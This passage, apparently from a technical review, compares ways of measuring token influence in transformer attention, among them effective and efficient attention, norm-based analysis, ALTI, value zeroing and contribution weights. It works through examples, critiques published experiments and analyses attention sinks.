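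The table also seems to contain an error. The raw percentages for RTE and QNLI are identical in four of the five categories, although the tasks use different data and separately trained models. The QNLI figures add up to 100.3, which is more than rounding can explain, so the QNLI row is more likely to be wrong.

### Did padding create the null space?

For texts of up to 64 tokens, BERT's effective attention normally equals its raw attention. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) likewise found the two identical for short texts. Many GLUE texts are that short. For example, Brunner and colleagues report that inputs in the MRPC development set have 26 to 92 tokens, with an average of 58.

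On MRPC, the two categories with vertical stripes fell from 46.7% of maps to 16.6%, a relative drop of 64%. If maps from texts of 64 tokens or fewer can't change, and vertical stripes are equally common in short and long texts, then at least 64% of the maps must have come from texts longer than 64 tokens, which is unlikely given an average length of 58.

Padding is a possible explanation. Software often adds dummy tokens to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. The model gives these tokens no attention weight, but they still have value vectors. Sun and Marasović set a maximum length of 128 tokens, and padding every text to that length would give every head a null space of at least 64 dimensions.

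Suppose a text has two tokens with value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a head gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. There is no null space, so the effective weights are also 0.8 and 0.2. If the projection also includes two padding tokens, each with the value vector (1, 0), the first token's effective weight falls to 0.27 and each padding token gets 0.27. The row then looks diffuse, although the head gave the padding no weight. Leaving masked tokens out of the value matrix, including those hidden by a causal mask, fixes this.

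The paper does not say whether its inputs were padded. Its appendix uses the model's maximum input length, 512, as the length in the null-space argument, rather than the number of tokens in the text, which would be consistent with padding. The SST-2 results suggest the inputs were not padded, since short sentences without padding would change little, and SST-2 changed least. The pattern percentages are therefore weak evidence about effective attention as Brunner and colleagues defined it.

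### [SEP] loses weight but [CLS] does not

Sun and Marasović also measured attention by type of token in the last layer, where the model uses the final vector of [CLS] to make its classification. With raw attention, [SEP] was one of the two most heavily weighted types when the heads updated [CLS], on every task except QNLI. With effective attention, it kept that position only on SST-2. Punctuation also lost weight, while nouns, pronouns and verbs gained weight.

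Part of the gain may come from using the largest weight when a text contained several tokens of one type. A text usually has many nouns but only one or two [SEP] tokens. If the projection scatters weight roughly at random over the text, the largest of the many noun weights will tend to exceed the weight on [SEP], even if the average weight on nouns doesn't rise.

[CLS] kept about the same weight. Sun and Marasović found the same result when the heads were updating other words, so it wasn't peculiar to [CLS] attending to itself. In Brunner and colleagues' example, however, [CLS] had lost nearly all its weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, which measures the length of each token's weighted vector, also found that [CLS] contributed little.

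The disagreement may come from differences between the models. Brunner and colleagues used BERT before any task-specific training, while Sun and Marasović had trained theirs to classify texts through [CLS]. It may also come from the measures. A token can keep its effective weight while contributing little, so the weight [CLS] kept doesn't show that it contributed much.

In a third test, Sun and Marasović compared attention before and after training on each task. The last two layers changed most in both raw and effective attention. They had expected the two to agree and treated this as a soundness check, so the result gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

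### Could the head have produced other weights?

Bhardwaj and colleagues accepted that many rows of weights give the same head output, but asked whether the head could have computed those rows. Its logits are dot products of queries and keys with $d_k$ components each, so the logit matrix has a rank of at most $d_k$, which is 64 in the standard design, however long the text is.

To see whether a head could have produced an alternative matrix of weights, we can work back from the weights to the logits:

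$$s_{ij} = \ln a_{ij} + c_i.$$

The constant $c_i$ can be anything, because adding a constant to a row of logits doesn't change its weights. The logarithms of an arbitrary weight matrix can form a matrix of nearly full rank, and the best choice of constants lowers the rank by at most one. A head with short keys therefore can't produce many of the alternative attention weights in Brunner and colleagues' proof.

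Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer they had trained on IMDB film reviews. They sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each review. Every alternative had non-negative weights, rows that summed to one, and the same head output as the original. They built each one by combining the null-space patterns with random coefficients and scaling the result until no weight was negative. The head could not have produced any of these alternatives, because their logits all had full rank, which exceeded the head's limit of 64.

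Random sampling is a poor way to search for the exceptions, though. Matrices of low rank are so rare among all matrices that a random draw will practically never produce one, even if infinitely many would work. A rough count suggests that they do exist. Suppose the keys and value vectors both have $d$ components. Specifying an $n$-by-$n$ matrix of rank $d$ takes $d(2n-d)$ numbers. Of these, $d$ only add a constant to each row's logits, which softmax ignores. Matching the head output at all $n$ positions fixes another $nd$. What remains is

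$$d(2n-d) - d - nd = d(n-d-1).$$

For 128 tokens and $d = 64$, this leaves 4,032 numbers free to vary. Without the rank limit, the alternatives have $n(n-d-1)$, or 8,064, free dimensions. So the head can probably produce a large family of alternatives, but random draws from the larger space miss it. This count is not a proof, because the equations might interact in unexpected ways.

The count assumes that both queries and keys can change, but in a trained model reading a particular text, the keys are fixed. Each row then has only $d$ query components to choose and $d$ output components to match, so a small change to the query usually changes the output. With the keys fixed, the output may well determine the weights.

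Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves concluded only that weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, and that they can still fail to be unique. The objection also doesn't invalidate the calculation of effective attention. Splitting a row into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't requires only the row and the value vectors, whether or not the head could have produced any other row. Softmax often couldn't produce the effective attention weights either, because they needn't be positive or sum to one.

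### Changing the model instead

Bhardwaj and colleagues also proposed designs that make the weights easier to identify. One shortens the keys, which leaves fewer alternative weights within the rank limit. Another lengthens the value vectors to 512 components, the full length of a token's vector in their model, and adds the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them.

With the longer value vectors, the null space should be empty for texts of up to 512 tokens, but in the trained model it was empty only up to about 380. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that this may be because words that occur together have related meanings, so one token's vector is more likely to be a combination of others in a long text.

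The new designs didn't reduce accuracy on ten text-classification datasets. On IMDB, with 64-component keys, the standard design reached 80.3% and the design with longer value vectors reached 87.7%. But the standard design reached 88.4% with single-component keys. A head with these keys can do little more than rank the tokens on one scale, so these tasks may not need very selective attention. The results don't show how either change would affect a large language model.

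The second design requires a lot of computation for long texts. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the null space can be empty only if the value vectors have at least 4,096 components.

### Efficient attention

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, by Omar Naim and Nicholas Asher, changes the projection rather than the model. Like effective attention, the weights Naim and Asher wanted depend only on the output, but they also had to form a probability distribution. Their version, efficient attention, removes only the null-space patterns whose entries sum to zero. To compute it, one adds a column of ones to the value matrix and projects each row of weights onto the patterns that this larger matrix doesn't cancel. The projected row produces the same output as the original row and has the same sum.

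Efficient attention is closely related to effective attention. Let $w$ be the projection of a row of ones onto the left null space. When $w$ isn't zero, the efficient weights are

$$a^{\mathrm{eff}} = a^{\perp} + \frac{1 - \sum_j a^{\perp}_j}{\sum_j w_j}\, w.$$

We calculate how far the sum of the effective weights falls short of one, then make up the difference by adding a pattern that has no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues had rejected this kind of variant because it adds such a pattern.

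In the four-token example, the effective weights sum to 0.26, which is 0.74 short of 1. The pattern $w$ = (1, −0.2, 0.4, 0) sums to 1.2. Adding 0.74/1.2 times $w$ to the effective weights gives the efficient weights in the table. The last column shows how much the head output changes when we set each token's value vector to zero.

| Token | Attention weight | Effective attention | Efficient attention | Change with value zeroed |
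|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.70 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Efficient attention gives most of the weight back to the sink S, which adds nothing to the output. It also ranks A last, far below B, although A contributes the most. Effective attention happens to rank the four tokens in the same order as the last column.

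This happens because effective attention is the row with the smallest sum of squares among all rows that sum to one and give the same output. The sum of squares is smaller when the weights are more even. Moving weight from both S and A to B makes the row more even without changing the output, so the projection moves weight this way.

### Efficient weights can be negative

Naim and Asher claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative. A text with three tokens is enough to refute this. Suppose the value vectors have one component, with values −1, 0 and 1, and the head's weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The only pattern that changes neither the output nor the sum is (1, −2, 1). Its dot product with the weights is 0.97 and its squared length is 6, so we subtract 0.162 times the pattern:

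$$(0.98,\ 0.01,\ 0.01) - 0.162\,(1, -2, 1) = (0.82,\ 0.33,\ -0.15).$$

The resulting weights sum to one and give the correct output of −0.97, but the third is negative. This counterexample and the four-token results above are our own calculations, not the paper's.

The error is in the last step of the proof, which uses induction on the number of tokens. The case of two tokens is sound. To get from $n$ tokens to $n+1$, the proof writes the last weight in terms of the others and applies the result for $n$ tokens. That result assumes the $n$ weights sum to one, but the weights left after setting one token aside generally don't. In the counterexample, the first two efficient weights sum to 1.15.

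Requiring non-negative weights from the start could repair the definition, a possibility that Brunner and colleagues mentioned. Among all non-negative rows with the same output and a sum of one, exactly one has the smallest sum of squares. Finding this row requires an optimisation routine rather than a single projection. For the counterexample, the row is (0.97, 0.03, 0). For the four-token example, it matches efficient attention, whose weights were already non-negative. The repair therefore produces a true probability distribution but still gives S most of the weight.

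### Experiments with efficient attention

Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on models that Wiegreffe and Pinter had used in 2019. These models consist of an encoder, one attention layer and a decoder, and are not transformers. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB and SST), to tell world news from business news (AG News), and to tell baseball posts from hockey posts (20News).

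The first experiment replaced the original weights with the efficient ones and compared the predictions. The root mean square difference was 0.02 on three of the datasets and 0.03 on SST. Both sets of weights give the same attention layer output by construction, so the experiment only checks the numerical accuracy of the projection, though Naim and Asher take it as confirmation that the two sets lead to the same predictions. They attribute the differences to approximation errors, but the differences are surprisingly large for a replacement that should not change the predictions.

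The second experiment used adversarial weights, which were trained to differ from the original weights while giving nearly the same predictions. If only the output matters, the original and adversarial weights should have nearly the same efficient attention. Naim and Asher describe the differences as negligible when measured by Wasserstein distance. Their appendix also gives the distance between the two sets of weights divided by the sum of their lengths. On this scale, identical weights score 0, and two equally long rows with no tokens in common score 0.71.

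| Dataset | Difference in predictions, original and adversarial | Distance between efficient weights |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| IMDB | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| SST | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 20News | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Only the AG News weights are fairly close. On 20News the predictions also differ a good deal, so the theory doesn't require the efficient weights to match. The IMDB result is harder to reconcile with the description, although small differences in the layer's output can produce larger differences in the weights when some value vectors are nearly dependent. Naim and Asher caution that such distances were less robust than their main measure.

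The third experiment was meant to show that different efficient weights give different predictions. Naim and Asher replaced each weight $a$ with $1 - a$ and projected the result, and the predictions changed on all four datasets. But in a text of 100 tokens, the replaced weights sum to 99 instead of 1. No attention layer with softmax could produce them, so a change in prediction is unsurprising. Among rows that sum to 1, different efficient weights always give different outputs from the attention layer, but whether the prediction also changes depends on the rest of the model.

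Naim and Asher say they lacked space to test modern transformers but expect their results to carry over. The algebra does carry over, but the experiments don't establish that efficient attention identifies the tokens that matter, as an explanation would have to.

### Reading the weight of a single token

Efficient attention, like effective attention, depends on the value vectors and the head output, not directly on where the head attended. When all the head's weight is on B, efficient attention gives a third each to S, A and B, while effective attention gives A twice as much as B.

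Two tokens with the same value vector therefore always have the same effective weight, even if the head attended to only one of them. In the first layer of a model that adds no position information to its value vectors, every occurrence of a word has the same value vector, and so the same effective weight. In deeper layers the value vectors differ but may still be similar.

In an example from Sun and Marasović, one head's raw attention on an RTE text highlighted [SEP], while its effective attention highlighted every mention of "antibiotics", a noun that "new" modifies. They present this as a linguistic feature that raw attention had hidden. But the same pattern could appear if the head had attended to a single mention, or if a mixture of other tokens had produced a similar output. Checking the raw weights on the individual mentions would help distinguish these cases.

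In long texts the projection also makes rows look more diffuse. With 4,096 tokens and a value matrix of rank 128, a fully attended token keeps only about 3% of its weight on average. The projection also determines what happens to the rest. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects rows onto the patterns that affect the output. A fully attended token $j$ has the effective weight $P_{jj}$, and because projecting twice is the same as projecting once, the squares of the whole row add up to the same number:

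$$\sum_l P_{jl}^2 = P_{jj}.$$

The token's own share of the row's squared weight is therefore $P_{jj}^2 / P_{jj} = P_{jj}$. For a token that keeps the average weight of 3%, the other 4,095 tokens hold 97% of the squared weight, although their original attention weights were zero.

The attended token would usually still stand out, with a weight of 0.031 compared with a typical size of about 0.0027 for the others. So the largest effective weight in a long row may well belong to the right token, unless another token has a similar or longer value vector. The spread of the smaller weights is much less informative.

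### Entropy of effective attention

Effective weights can be negative, so anyone computing their entropy has to choose how to convert them into probabilities first. This choice can affect the entropy more than the attention pattern does. The table shows three ways to convert the earlier row with effective weights of 0.32 and −0.16.

| Conversion | Converted weights | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
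| Subtract the smallest weight, then rescale | 1, 0 | 1.0 |
| Square, then rescale | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Take absolute values, then rescale | 0.67, 0.33 | 1.9 |

Kobyzev and colleagues' convention of subtracting the smallest weight can make a concentrated row in a long text look almost uniform. It also always sets the most negative token's weight to zero, even if that token has a large effect on the output.

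Taking absolute values or squares avoids both problems, but it doesn't distinguish a token that adds to the output from one that cancels part of it. Squaring also reduces the influence of the many small weights that the projection creates.

A comparison has to apply the chosen conversion to the raw weights as well, because the conversion can change their entropy too. In the four-token example, subtracting the smallest weight lowers the entropy of the raw weights from 0.91 to 0.60 nats.

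### Missing tests on predictions and current models

No published study appears to rank tokens by effective attention, alter the top-ranked ones and measure the effect on a model's prediction. For a single head, we can work out some cases without an experiment. When all the weight is on B, zeroing A's value vector changes nothing and zeroing B's removes the entire output, so effective attention ranks them in the wrong order. In the original four-token example, it ranks all the tokens correctly. An experiment is needed to show which case is more typical of trained models, and whether the ranking also holds for predictions.

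No published work appears to have applied effective attention to current large language models. Two recent papers refine attention weights without using a null space. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a simple model to predict, from attention weights, how a language model's output would change if parts of its source text were removed. The simple model performs about as well as a more compute-intensive method that removes parts of each text in turn. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) compares raw weights with weights multiplied by the lengths of the tokens' transformed vectors.

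The computation required is probably not the main obstacle. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* points out that fast attention software such as FlashAttention never stores the attention weights, so methods that use them must recompute them. Effective attention doesn't need them, because its least-squares formula uses only the head output and the value vectors. For value vectors with 128 components, the matrix $V^\top V$ in that formula is 128-by-128 at any text length. In a model with a causal mask, each new token adds $v_j v_j^\top$ to that matrix, where $v_j$ is a column vector.

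## Measures that use the size and direction of value vectors

Effective attention can leave a token's weight unchanged even if the token adds almost nothing to the head output. A more direct approach is to measure the vector that each token adds, $a_{ij} v_j$. Existing measures of this vector differ in how they treat its length and direction and in how much of the layer they include.

### Weight times length

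Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the simplest version, norm-based analysis, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. (A norm is the length of a vector.) They apply the output matrix to each value vector and multiply the length of the result by the attention weight:

$$a_{ij} \lVert v_j W_O \rVert.$$

In the four-token example, the scores of S, A, B and C are 0, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. Each score is the size of the change in the head's output when we set that token's value vector to zero, so for a single head the norm measures this effect without a second run of the model.

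The extra factor matters only if the vectors differ in length. In BERT-base, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head averaged 22% of their mean, compared with 12% for the token vectors that enter a layer. Most of the variation therefore comes from the value and output matrices, which stretch some directions more than others.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length on Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages. It was −0.69 for the delimiter [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Large weights on special tokens and punctuation therefore tend to go with short vectors, so these tokens contribute little. For [SEP], this supports the no-op account.

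Rarer words also had longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly through their value vectors, so most of this effect would not appear in a map of attention weights.

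### A test on translation

Translation lets us check these measures against human judgment, because people can mark which words in two sentences correspond. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English, then matched each English word to the German word with the highest score in a given layer. The table shows the percentage error against human alignments in the best layer, averaged over five training runs.

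| English word to match | By attention weight | By norm |
|---|---|---|
| The word the model is about to write | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word it has just written | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Early layers tend to attend to the German counterpart of the word just written, and later layers to the counterpart of the next word. Norms gave more accurate alignments than attention weights in both cases, partly because the end-of-sentence marker often had a large weight but a short vector. The norms' alignment error was 25.0%, between the 28.4% of fast_align and the 21.0% of GIZA++, two dedicated alignment programs.

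Finding the best layer normally requires the human alignments. Choosing the layer with the largest average norm identified the best layer for the word just written, but gave an error of 83.0% for the next word. The test measures agreement with human judgments of which words correspond, so it doesn't establish that the model's translation depended on those words.

### The disagreement over [CLS]

Norm-based analysis and effective attention agree about [SEP] in BERT but disagree about [CLS]. [CLS] contributes little by norm, but Sun and Marasović found that it keeps its weight in effective attention. Both results could hold even for the same model if the value vector of [CLS] is short but points in a direction that no other token covers.

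Sun and Marasović trained BERT to classify texts through [CLS], which might have given that token such a vector. They suggested a formal comparison of the two methods. This would require applying both to the same model and texts. Setting the value vector of [CLS] to zero would then show how much the output relied on that vector.

### Adding the residual connection and normalisation

A head's output is only one part of what a layer passes on. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi and colleagues extended the method to the whole attention block, which includes all the heads, the residual connection and layer normalisation. Normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each component by a learned number. If the vector $y$ is a sum of parts $y_j$, one from each token,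 then each part becomes

$$g(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma,$$

where $m$ is the mean, $s$ the standard deviation, $\gamma$ the learned numbers, and $\odot$ means multiplying component by component. Apart from a learned constant, the results add up exactly to the block's output. They don't give the exact effect of removing a token, however, because removal would also change $s(y)$.

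The extension greatly reduces the measured influence of other tokens. In BERT-base, they account for 97.1% of attention weight, and for 85.2% when vector lengths replace weights. Adding the residual connection lowers the figure to 22.3%, and then adding normalisation lowers it to 18.8%. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that the residual connection dominates this ratio, and that the vector it carries forward already contains context from earlier layers. The objection is fair if one wants to know how much context a vector holds, because the ratio measures only how much a single attention block adds.

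### ALTI

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, used the same decomposition but argued that length is a poor measure of contribution. It ignores direction, and a few components with unusually large values can dominate it. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each token's part $t_{ij}$ is to the block's output $y_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ij} \rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ik} \rVert_1)}.$$

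The subscript 1 means we sum the absolute values of the components instead of taking the straight-line length, which limits the influence of very large components. For the example head alone, the formula gives S, A, B and C shares of 0, 0.500, 0.375 and 0.125.

Closeness can fail when large vectors cancel. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2, which sum to a one-component output of 1. Their distances from the output are 2 and 3, both greater than the output's length, so both tokens score zero and the shares are undefined. This is less likely in a full attention block, because the residual connection usually makes the output long compared with what any other token adds.

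Ferrando and colleagues combined the shares from all layers, deleted the top-ranked tokens from the input, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaged over several deletion rates. A larger fall means the deleted tokens mattered more to the prediction. For BERT on the film-review dataset SST-2, the average fall was 0.134 when they ranked tokens by vector length and 0.300 when they used straight-line distance to the output. Measuring distance with absolute values instead raised it only to 0.317, so most of the gain came from replacing length with distance. ALTI leaves out the classifier on top of the transformer, so it can't show why the model chose one class over another.

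### Value zeroing

Value zeroing scores a token by how much the direction of the layer's output changes when the token's value vectors are set to zero. Unlike ALTI, it includes the effect of the feed-forward network. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tests it on sentences in which one word determines the grammatical number of another. For example, in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". The verb is hidden, and each measure is evaluated by how much of its score falls on "pictures".

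Value zeroing gave these cue words a larger share than the other measures of mixing did, while raw attention did worse than random scores. This test assumes that to fill in the right word, a model must draw on the cue directly in the layer under study. But the model could also get the cue's grammatical number from another position that already contains it.

The paper also trained a classifier to predict, from the hidden word's vector at each layer, whether the word was singular or plural. The classifier tended to do well at layers where value zeroing favoured the cue, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But the classifier's performance rose steadily with depth, so any score that rises with depth would correlate well with it. Gradient-based scores fall with depth, and their correlations were as low as −0.97.

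A third test comes closer to measuring token importance. It replaces each input word in turn with an unknown-word marker and records how much the probability of the correct answer drops. The table gives the rank correlation between this drop and each measure, combined over all layers.

| Measure | BERT before fine-tuning | BERT after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | −0.10 | −0.07 |
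| Weight times length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Length, with residual and normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing had the highest correlation, at 0.31, but its ranking still often differs from the ranking by effect on the answer. Including more of the attention block didn't reliably help, since adding the residual connection and normalisation made the length-based scores worse. Some of the mismatch may come from the paper's method of combining layers, which multiplies their scores together.

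### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone proposed a measure that keeps the sign of each token's contribution. The contribution weight projects the vector a token adds onto the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (a_{ij} v_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, v_j).$$

Here $v_j$ and $o_i$ are the value and output vectors after multiplication by $W_O$. The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

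In the example, the output (0.35, 0.05) has a squared length of 0.125. A adds (0.20, 0), whose dot product with the output is 0.07, so its contribution weight is 0.07/0.125 = 0.56. The other weights are 0.42 for B, 0.02 for C and 0 for S. C's weight, the product of the factors 0.05, 2.83 and 0.14, is low because its vector is nearly perpendicular to the output.

Contribution weights always sum to one, because the vectors that the tokens add sum to the output. Individual weights can be negative or greater than one. In the earlier case, the two tokens add 3 and −2, so the output is 1 and the weights are 3 and −2. Weights can become very large when the tokens' vectors nearly cancel and leave a short output.

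Cunningham and Cirone also defined a version that replaces the output of one head with the combined output of all the heads in the layer. The two versions can give very different results. Suppose a second head adds (−0.35, 0.05) to the example, which makes the combined output (0, 0.10). The contribution weights of A and B become zero, and C's rises from 0.02 to 0.50, even though the first head is unchanged.

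### Removing tokens from four language models

Cunningham and Cirone tested the whole-layer version on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They scored each token in each head by its average contribution to its own position and all later ones. They then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the change in perplexity. If the measure is good, zeroing the highest-scoring tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and zeroing the lowest-scoring ones should raise it only a little.

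They compared contribution weights with raw attention, attention times vector length, and that product divided by the length of the layer's output. On GSM8K, contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate. The measures ranked similarly on educational web text, except for DeepSeek-7B when they removed top tokens. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, contribution weights also preserved accuracy on question-answering and language tasks at higher removal rates than the other measures did.

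The results favour measures that include the value vector's direction, though the set-up especially suits contribution weights. If we remove several tokens from a layer at once, the sum of their contribution weights is exactly the share of the output's length in its original direction that the layer loses, before later effects. Lengths don't add up like this, because perpendicular parts may cancel. An advantage in removing large groups of tokens may therefore not carry over to removing one. The tests also used the absolute values of the contributions, so they don't show whether the signs are informative. They did not include ALTI, value zeroing or effective attention.

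Dividing by the output's length produced a small improvement over attention times vector length. Cunningham and Cirone take this as a sign that a head's influence relative to the whole layer matters. But at any one position, they divide the scores of all the heads by the same number, so the division can only change how much each position counts in a token's average.

### What happens when the test includes sinks

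In their main test, Cunningham and Cirone did not remove attention sinks, which they identified as tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the start marker. They argued that removing sinks would confound a test about meaningful content. An appendix repeats the test but allows sinks to be removed.

When sinks were included, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the largest contribution weights caused a more gradual decline. Cunningham and Cirone conclude that attention wrongly ranks sinks as critical. But their test counts a measure as better if removing its top-ranked tokens does more damage, so attention is the better measure in this half of the test.

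Removing low-scoring tokens also damaged Qwen3-8B early. This model has several sinks, and most of the measures, including contribution weights, rank some sinks low. A model can therefore need a token's value vector even when the token contributes little to a layer's output. The main result is best read as comparing how well the measures rank tokens other than sinks.

### What the regressions describe

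Cunningham and Cirone also studied which of the three factors accounts for most of the variation in contribution weights. They fitted straight lines to predict the contribution weights in LLaMA-3.1-8B from one factor or the product of two. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variance that each fit explains.

| Factors | First token | Other tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.079 | 0.449 | 0.055 |
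| Attention × length | 0.157 | 0.579 | 0.489 |
| Attention × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 | 0.305 |
| Length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

For tokens after the first, attention alone explains less than half the variance in contribution weights, and adding the cosine raises $R^2$ to 0.834. These results describe how the formula behaves on real data, but they don't validate it as a measure of importance, because the regression predicts contribution weights from the factors used to compute them. The product of all three factors would give an $R^2$ of exactly 1 whether or not the model's predictions depended on the tokens with large contributions.

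The table shows why maps of attention and contribution look different. It also shows that the paper's claim that direction matters more than length holds within each group of tokens, but not when the groups are combined, where length adds more than direction. This is probably because the first token has very high attention but a short value vector, so length is needed to tell it apart from other tokens with high attention.

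### The entropy of contributions

Cunningham and Cirone computed the entropy of contribution weights by taking the absolute value of each weight and rescaling each row to sum to one. The table shows the average entropy, in nats, on web text.

| Measure | LLaMA-1B | LLaMA-3B | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all tokens | 1.40 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Attention, no first token | 2.42 | 2.54 | 2.61 |
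| Attention × length, all tokens | 2.15 | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| Attention × length, no first token | 2.39 | 2.51 | 2.58 |
| Contribution, all tokens | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.79 |
| Contribution, no first token | 2.14 | 2.20 | 2.27 |

Leaving out the first token raises LLaMA-8B's attention entropy from 1.21 to 2.61, or from about 3.4 effective tokens to 13.6. The full rows therefore have low entropy largely because of the sink. Leaving out the first token also makes contribution look more concentrated than attention, the reverse of the result when it is included.

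Cunningham and Cirone infer that the direction of the value vectors sharpens a head's selection of tokens. But entropy would fall somewhat even with random directions, because multiplying a row of many similar weights by unrelated factors makes it less even. If the cosines were drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, multiplying the weights by their absolute values and rescaling would lower the entropy of a long row by about 0.28 nats. The observed entropy falls by 0.25 to 0.31 nats from attention times length to contribution. A comparison with shuffled cosines would show whether real value vectors concentrate the contributions more than chance would.

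### Do sinks oppose other tokens?

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with the value vectors of later tokens, which averaged about 0.2 with one another. Cunningham and Cirone conclude that the first token, as an attention sink, actively suppresses information by cancelling part of what other tokens add. Otherwise, they argue, many small attention weights would add up and push the output in the direction that most value vectors share.

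Let $\sigma$ be the sink's attention weight, $v_s$ its value vector, and $w$ the average of the other value vectors under their rescaled weights. The output's squared length is then

$$\lVert o \rVert^2 = \sigma^2 \lVert v_s \rVert^2 + 2\sigma(1-\sigma)\, v_s \cdot w + (1-\sigma)^2 \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

When $v_s$ and $w$ point in partly opposite directions, the middle term is negative and shortens the output. Cunningham and Cirone found that the output was shortest at a sink weight below 1, and took this as evidence of cancellation. But the minimum is also below 1 when $v_s$ is perpendicular to $w$ and the middle term is zero. For example, if $w$ has length 1 and $v_s$ has length 0.2, the output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.96 when the vectors are perpendicular and 0.93 when their cosine is −0.2.

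With the same lengths and a cosine of −0.2, a sink weight of 0.70 leaves 30% of the weight for the other tokens, which shrinks their combined vector from length 1 to 0.30. Adding the sink's own vector then changes the output's length from 0.300 to 0.305. Nearly all the suppression here comes from softmax, and the sink's contribution weight is positive, at 0.12. The paper's average for the first token in LLaMA-8B is also positive, with a contribution weight of 0.142 and 71% of the attention. The paper gives identical figures for LLaMA-3B, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. Sinks may well oppose the output in particular heads, but on average the first token adds to the layer's output.

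Cunningham and Cirone also shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter, so the model uses it. This counts against treating a real sink as a token with a value of exactly zero. The experiment doesn't show what the vector is for, because shrinking it reduces both the part that opposes other tokens' value vectors and the part perpendicular to them. Later layers may simply rely on getting a nearly constant vector from the sink. Removing only the opposing part would separate these explanations.

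Their remaining evidence is that short head outputs lay outside the range of directions covering 90% of the other value vectors, and that setting the sink's value to zero moved these outputs inside it. That move is nearly unavoidable because, without the sink, the output is a sum of the other value vectors with positive weights, so it normally falls within their range of directions.

### The measures side by side

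The table applies each measure to the example head alone. The last column gives the change in direction after zeroing a value vector, measured as one minus the cosine. In practice, ALTI also includes the residual connection and normalisation, and value zeroing compares the outputs of whole layers.

| Token | Attention weight | Weight × length | ALTI formula | Contribution weight | Value zeroing |
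|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.56 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.42 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.010 |

All four measures that use value vectors rank A first and S last, as effective attention does, but they differ on C. Its contribution weight is tiny because it adds little in the output's main direction. Value zeroing ranks C above B for the same reason, since removing C changes the output's direction, while removing B mostly shortens it. If the next part of the model responds mainly to the vector's second coordinate, C is the most important token in the head.

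The measures disagree more when contributions cancel. Suppose S's value vector is (−0.5, 0) instead of zero. S now adds (−0.35, 0), which exactly cancels A and B, and the output is (0, 0.05). S has the highest score by length (0.35) and C the lowest (0.05), but C has all the contribution weight and the other three tokens have none. Yet zeroing A's value would change the output by 0.20, four times the output's length. A token can therefore have a contribution weight near zero even when removing it would change the output substantially.

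The right measure depends on what the rest of the model does with the vector. Length is appropriate if changes of the same size matter equally, whatever their direction, and contribution weights are appropriate if only the part along the existing output matters. Value zeroing with cosine distance ignores changes in length, which is reasonable when a later normalisation step removes them. ALTI treats closeness to the output as contribution, so it can't distinguish a token whose vector opposes the output from one whose vector far overshoots it.

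### Beyond a single layer

All these measures treat the attention weights as fixed. They give S a score of zero in the original example, although removing its key would change the output more than removing any other token's key. Including that effect requires recomputing the softmax.

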